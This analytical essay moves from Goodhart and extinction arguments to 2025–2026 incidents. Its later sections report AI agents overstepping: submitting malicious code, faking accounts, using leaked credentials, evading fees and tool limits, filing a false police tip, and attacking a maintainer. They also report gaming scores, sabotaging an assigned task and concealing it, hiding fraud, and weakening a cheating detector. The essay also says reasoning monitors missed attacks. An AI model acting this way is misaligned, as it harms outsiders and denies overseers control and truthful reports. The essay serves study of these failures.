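None of these experiments came close to hurting anyone. Marklund and colleagues accept that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix the objective afterwards. A chatbot's bias towards weddings doesn't show that over-optimisation could cause a disaster, so that claim needs a separate argument.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, give the boldest version of the claim, Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, which holds that "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme," would cause human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, but they set out a typical argument for it, which goes as follows. Nobody can specify human values perfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. An agent with a slightly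 wrong goal has reasons to take the world apart, since almost anything can serve as a resource. Taking enough of it apart would kill people, who depend on their bodies and surroundings. Restrictions won't stop a sufficiently powerful agent, because it can work through other people, build machines that the restrictions don't cover, tamper with the restrictions, or do something nobody foresaw.

The argument depends mostly on the step about restrictions, which is true almost by definition for an agent of unlimited power. Kovarik and colleagues call this the weak version of the law for that reason. It applies only in the limit of extreme optimisation and does not specify how much optimisation would be too much. It could therefore be true but never matter, if no system gets close enough to that limit.

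They mainly ask how anyone could check the argument. They compare it to a dispute about whether a rocket will reach the Moon. An inaccurate model can still be useful, but a model in which the Moon doesn't move can't settle an argument about the Moon's movement. Similarly, a useful model of extinction risk can't treat "human" or "harm" as basic labels. It must let the agent take apart nearly anything, include an outcome that stands for extinction, and offer at least one way around the restrictions. CoastRunners doesn't meet these requirements, because the worst that can happen is a crashed boat. The 2022 curves don't either, because the only possible action is writing text and the only possible harm is a bad answer.

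A rigorous proof would also require that experts can work out the best strategy for each goal, which is feasible only in simple worlds. A model that meets the other conditions is likely to be far too complicated for that. Nobody should test the law by direct experiment without already being confident that it is false. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, if it exists.

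That may be too gloomy, because researchers can test some of the argument's steps separately, even if it is a fair verdict on proving or refuting the whole argument at once. They can observe in a weak system whether a real agent gets round a restriction that stands between it and a high score, and in 2026 they did. Kovarik and colleagues themselves allow that a world too complicated to solve can still be a good place for experiments.

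### How wrong can a goal be?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the idea that value is fragile, which he traces to Yudkowsky. On this view, optimising hard enough for a goal only slightly different from the right one leads to a worthless future. The best argument Carlsmith knows for it resembles the one about tails. The right goal and the slightly wrong one agree on the options people are used to, but extreme optimisation searches a vastly larger range, where the agreement may break down. If it does, the option that scores highest on the wrong goal is no better than a random one by the standard of the right goal.

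How bad that is depends on what a random option looks like, and so on how much of the world the system can rearrange. In Kwa and colleagues' theorem, true value falls back to the average for the starting model, which writes ordinary, readable text, so the failure only wastes a training run. If the options are all the ways of arranging the matter and energy within reach, the average one contains nobody, and the same mathematical result would mean human extinction.

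Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. Yudkowsky's examples of small changes include removing boredom, so that people repeat one perfect experience for ever, and removing contact with reality. The researcher Katja Grace has pointed out that these are rather particular ways of being slightly wrong. They leave out something important altogether, as the incomplete objectives in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model do. A goal that includes everything people value but gets the proportions a little wrong might do much better.

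Carlsmith also objects that the argument proves too much, since it would apply to people as well as machines. People's values differ too. Some of his friends would be content with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky regards as nearly worthless. If small differences are fatal under extreme optimisation, most people would be as bad as paperclip maximisers by one another's values, and nobody could trust anyone else with the future, or even trust themselves after reading a book that changed their mind. Carlsmith doubts this because he thinks a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. He suggests that if value is less fragile between humans, the reasons might show how fragile it is between humans and various kinds of AI.

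The objection is a good one, but it has a possible answer. People share bodies, upbringings and much of their culture, so their values may differ mostly in emphasis, whereas a training process might leave some values out entirely. Nobody has measured either kind of difference under anything like extreme optimisation. Carlsmith also notes that human wants might level off, so someone who already has plenty gains little from more. If that makes people safer to trust with power, designers could try to give an AI wants that level off too.

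### Trained systems don't fully satisfy their objectives

The argument so far has assumed that a trained system maximises its proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls this the objective satisfaction assumption and argues that it is almost certainly false for any real system. The paper lists three sources of error. A network of limited size can't represent the ideal solution exactly. The network also learns from a finite sample of situations, so a program that has seen insects only among leaves may fail to recognise one on a bare wall. Finally, training stops before it finds the best available settings, often because developers choose to stop it.

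This could be reassuring, because if training doesn't produce maximisers, what a perfect maximiser of a reward model would do has limited relevance, much as Turner came to think that a reward is not a system's goal. Maier and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that training errors add a second gap to the one between the proxy and what people want, and that developers can't close either. Strong optimisation might exploit both, and they argue that nobody can work out beforehand how much is too much, because that would require a formula for what people want. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, and that without one it is liable to end in an irreversible loss of control.

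They are right that the two gaps are different, and that a perfect reward model would not guarantee a well-behaved system. But the gaps don't always add up. They count stopping early as an error, yet it is also the simplest protection against a flawed proxy. They call harmful over-optimisation a plausible default because an AI's score leaves out many things, and the discrepancy could grow in any of them. But if, as they also say, nobody can measure the tail of that discrepancy, then nobody knows that it is heavy. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed. Developers also don't need to know the breaking point beforehand if they can notice when they have passed it. With a chatbot, they can keep asking people how good its answers are. That stops working when people can't judge the result, as with the robot hand, or when the system can prevent them from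 correcting it.

Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity, but don't say by how much. Aouad and colleagues suggest one possible limit, at least for training on human comparisons, which is that the KL budget should grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This allows at most about 12.6 nats for 300,000 comparisons, and doubling that budget would take about 90 billion comparisons.

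## AI agents that went beyond their assignments, 2025 to 2026

AI agents can run commands, open accounts and send messages, often for hours with nobody watching each step, whereas a chatbot that steers every story towards a wedding can only write text. By 2026 such agents had accessed computers and contacted people unrelated to their assignments. Minsky's machine oversteps because it pursues its goal too hard. Real agents might overstep for the same reason, but they might also misjudge their situation, behave erratically, or have picked up bad aims in training.

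### An exercise that reached a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models for dangerous abilities. Its *Incident Report* explains that it uses deliberately permissive conditions to find out what the models could do for an attacker. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

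In the worst run, the agent submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project, created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed, but calls the incident serious.

Retrieving a flag is a closed-ended goal, like proving a theorem. Minsky's theorem-proving machine has most to gain from a takeover when ordinary work is nearly hopeless, and an agent that can't find a legitimate way into a network is in much the same position. But Minsky's machine knows that people will object and goes ahead anyway. Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", meaning simulated characters in the exercise. If it really believed this, the incident was mainly a mistake of fact.

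### What changed the attack rate

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident for AISI in a simulator with no internet connection. They started just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier work, and the researchers edited that summary. Each edit added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, or that the internet was real. They either let the model carry on for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of editing, from no edits to 16.

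After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 edits in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. The sample is small, but a model that continued the attack less than 88% of the time would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of doing so in all 25 runs.

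Adding a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK" had a much larger effect. With that section and the 16 edits, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs, down from 25. Järviniemi and colleagues find even three concerning, which seems right, but the drop is at least as informative. The model attacked far less often once it was told that the assignment ruled this out, whereas telling it who would get hurt made no visible difference. That is close to literal-mindedness, since nobody who sets a security exercise wants the model to attack strangers, whether or not the instructions mention them. The match isn't exact, because a maximiser that cared only about the flag would have ignored the ban too, unless it expected a penalty.

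Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion let it finish the task acceptably. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common, found in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files. In about a third of answers, models argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the route they had found must be part of it. In about 12%, they treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although that was the actual year.

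Every invalid argument observed from Mythos 5 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A merely confused model would presumably have made some mistakes in the other direction. Lack of ability doesn't explain the errors either, because less capable Claude models made fewer of them. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, although it found no evidence for this.

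A model that answers a direct question correctly may not use the same knowledge in the middle of a long task, so the gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did does not necessarily show dishonesty. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model's safety training may have carried over better to answering questions than to difficult tasks. They also suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning helps them finish tasks, but they had no access to the details of that training and call their evidence indirect.

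The best explanation for this incident is that the model pursued its task too hard. Its judgement was poor, but its errors consistently favoured continuing the task.

### One model or many

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security exercises, each starting with a summary of failed attempts, and counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking |
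|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
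| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had attack rates of zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly declined, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly thought an attack wouldn't work. GPT-5.5's more capable successors attacked in 7% and 32% of runs. This fits the argument about strength, which predicts that a system can seem harmless because it lacks good options, as the weak pi machine did. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, because the model ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

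The newer Claude models are an exception to the pattern, because they attacked far less than Mythos 5. But they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is better conduct and how much is better recognition of tests, so the results are weaker evidence that training can make models more capable without making them overstep more. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tools' results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may be a poor guide to what it would do on a real network.

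### Four earlier incidents

Anthropic had already found similar conduct in its own security exercises, and in September 2026 it published an assessment of four incidents, involving seven runs, in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

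In July the company had described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September the company had changed its mind, and it regretted saying so much about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. In one test, it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident without the surrounding task. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the system was real. Several times, when the original saw signs that it was on the real internet, it had also noted that its next step would work whether or not it was in a simulation.

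The other models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. This seems like poor judgement. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether its internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, and stopped attacking once it saw its mistake. It may have stopped by chance, since it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode.

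Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that the agents had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with each other or tried to evade oversight. This is the best evidence that these models had no hostile aims, though it comes from the company that made them. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently.

When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's exercises, those two newer models had rates of 1% or less. At least one of Anthropic's recreations has no solution within the permitted scope, so a model must overstep or fail, which may explain some of the difference. Whatever the cause, a low rate in one set of exercises is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another.

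The models' lack of malice also made their conduct harder to catch. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's attack on the software library, because it too concluded from the reasoning that everything was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen did better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that stops an attempted escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

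### Smaller trespasses on real websites

Most known oversteps are much less dramatic. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what Claude did on real websites during the company's tests and everyday internal use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got round the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the conduct much less severe than the security incidents. It withheld the organisations' names and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

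In most of these cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. A fee is a good example because its purpose is obvious. A system that treats the fee as just another obstacle to getting the data is being literal-minded in a small way, and these cases fit well as mild examples of pursuing a goal too hard.

Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The incident is a weaker example of literal-minded optimisation. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line of models, so great capability can't be the explanation, and it is hard to see what goal a false tip about a murder would serve. Poor judgement seems a more likely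 cause.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from outside the companies' own tests. A maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, rejected code proposed by an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The agent used harmful means to pursue an innocent goal, getting its code accepted. On that description, pursuing the goal too hard explains the attack better than incoherence does, though one episode is little evidence of how often such agents behave this way.

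### Gaming the score

These incidents came to light because something went wrong outside the test, but cheating inside a test is easier to count. METR gave frontier models automatically scored programming and AI research tasks, and reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that some models raised their scores without doing the work, for instance by interfering with the measurement of a program's speed. OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30% of its runs on a set of research tasks, but in under 1% on a larger set of software tasks. METR suggested that the rates differed because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks.

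When METR asked o3 ten times whether this behaviour matched what the user wanted, it said no every time, which rules out misunderstanding as the main cause. The difference between the two sets of tasks also suggests that o3 cheated mostly where it could find a way to, like the NetHack program that found a flaw earlier programs had missed. Strong optimisation against a flawed score explains this better than poor judgement or a hostile aim, and it is what we would expect from the over-optimisation curves. METR could count only the cheating it noticed, so both rates may be too low.

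If a model learns in training that only results count, it might also come to seek the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom described. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined this by comparing models that developers had trained directly by reinforcement learning to get results, such as OpenAI's o1, with models that had learned mainly from human feedback. The test consists of written tasks in which a model might, for example, try to gain resources or avoid shutdown. In an early trial, a model told to make money tried to copy itself. The paper reported a stronger tendency towards such goals in the models trained for results.

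This is only weak evidence that the strength of optimisation in training matters, because the models also differed in ability and the comparison can't separate the two effects. A model also has nothing to lose in a written scenario, whereas the pi machine's decision depended on what it stood to lose. Anthropic's later findings suggest that what the training rewards may matter more than whether developers use reinforcement learning. The company found biased reasoning in some of its reinforcement-learning runs, but the rate did not rise as training went on, and adding exercises aimed at good conduct reduced it.

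### Failures with no consistent aim

All this assumes that a failing agent is aiming at something. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They had models attempt the same tasks many times and split the errors into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. For squared errors,

average error = bias² + variance,

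incoherence = variance ÷ average error.

Suppose two agents each miss a target by 10. One always lands 10 too high, so its bias is 10, its variance is 0 and its incoherence is 0. A maximiser with the wrong goal would look like this agent. The other lands 10 too high half the time and 10 too low the other half, so its bias is 0, its variance is 100 and its incoherence is 1.

Hägele and colleagues found that, across the tasks and frontier models they measured, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were not reliably more coherent, and in several settings they were less so. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The models in *BioBlue*, which respected a limit for dozens of steps and then drifted away from it, arguably fit the same pattern.

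In replays of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 attacked 25 times out of 25 with 16 pieces of evidence in front of it. Once the researchers told it not to attack, the rate fell to 12%. If an agent attacks with probability p when it should never attack, its average squared error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so incoherence, the variance's share of the error, is 1 − p. Incoherence was therefore 0 before the ban and 0.88 after it. It can't explain the attacks that continued despite the evidence, but it might explain the three that continued despite the ban.

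The calculation also shows that the measure is poorly suited to rare disasters. Any yes-or-no failure that is rare enough counts as almost wholly incoherent, even if the agent persistently pursues a single goal each time it fails. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and in the most serious incident Mythos 5 kept looking for other ways to upload its package after earlier attempts failed.

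Hägele and colleagues still see reason for concern in their results. They argue that incoherence makes research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important, because a powerful system that reliably pursues a hidden goal of its own seems less likely. Incoherence best explains many failures on long tasks, but it doesn't explain the worst case of 2026 well.

### Working against the task

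An agent that pursued its goal too hard would do too much of what someone asked, but some agents in simulations from summer 2026 did the opposite. Lynch and colleagues ran twelve models 20 times each through a scenario set in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to remove a model's internal representations of its own introspection. Records in the scenario showed that the agent had objected and that the project lead had overruled it.

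Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one of those 11, it altered an input so that the procedure would have no effect, then reported a successful run. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked directly. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Many of those ten blocked or altered the work without permission but told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs.

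The agents set out to defeat their assigned task, so pursuing it too strongly can't explain what they did. Gemini's record of 19 out of 20 is also too consistent for incoherence to explain. The best explanation is that the model put another aim above its instructions. Calling that aim bad assumes what needs to be shown, because the objection was moral and the clearest wrong was the deception. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by testing them on Gemini 3.1 Pro and adjusting them, and Gemini said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often this would happen at a real company.

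The fraud scenario gave less consistent results. A fictional founder who is closing a company asks an agent to tell investors how much money they will get back, although the files show a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notices, left the payment out of a reassuring reply to a worried investor, and removed it from a spreadsheet. In another, it recognised the problem, passed facts from the founder's files to a lawyer, and warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. Unstable judgement explains why the agent was too obedient in one run and overstepped its role in the other better than any single goal does.

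### When cheating spreads

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) found that learning to cheat on tests can lead a model to develop hostile aims. The researchers gave an experimental model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding tasks in which cheating worked. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though no one had trained or told it to do so.

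The wider misbehaviour began at about the time the model learned to cheat in training. When researchers asked it to work on a program to detect such cheating, it tried to weaken the program in 12% of attempts. When asked about its goals, it sometimes reasoned privately that its real goal was to hack into Anthropic's servers, then gave a friendly answer. Ordinary training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some agentic tasks.

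In the paper's most useful experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. It kept cheating, but the spread into other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The optimisation was just as strong and the score just as flawed, which is evidence that the strength of optimisation does not explain all of the misbehaviour. The difference was whether the model learned to cheat as something permitted or forbidden. Learned bad aims are therefore the best explanation for the sabotage, although it began with cheating produced by optimising a flawed score.

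The experiment made cheating easier to learn than usual, so it shows that such a spread can happen in realistic training, but not how often it does. In a later review, Anthropic found no hostile aims behind the incidents with real targets, but warned that reward hacking gets harder to reduce in training as models advance. That gives the cheating, and whatever a model learns from it, more chances to go unnoticed.
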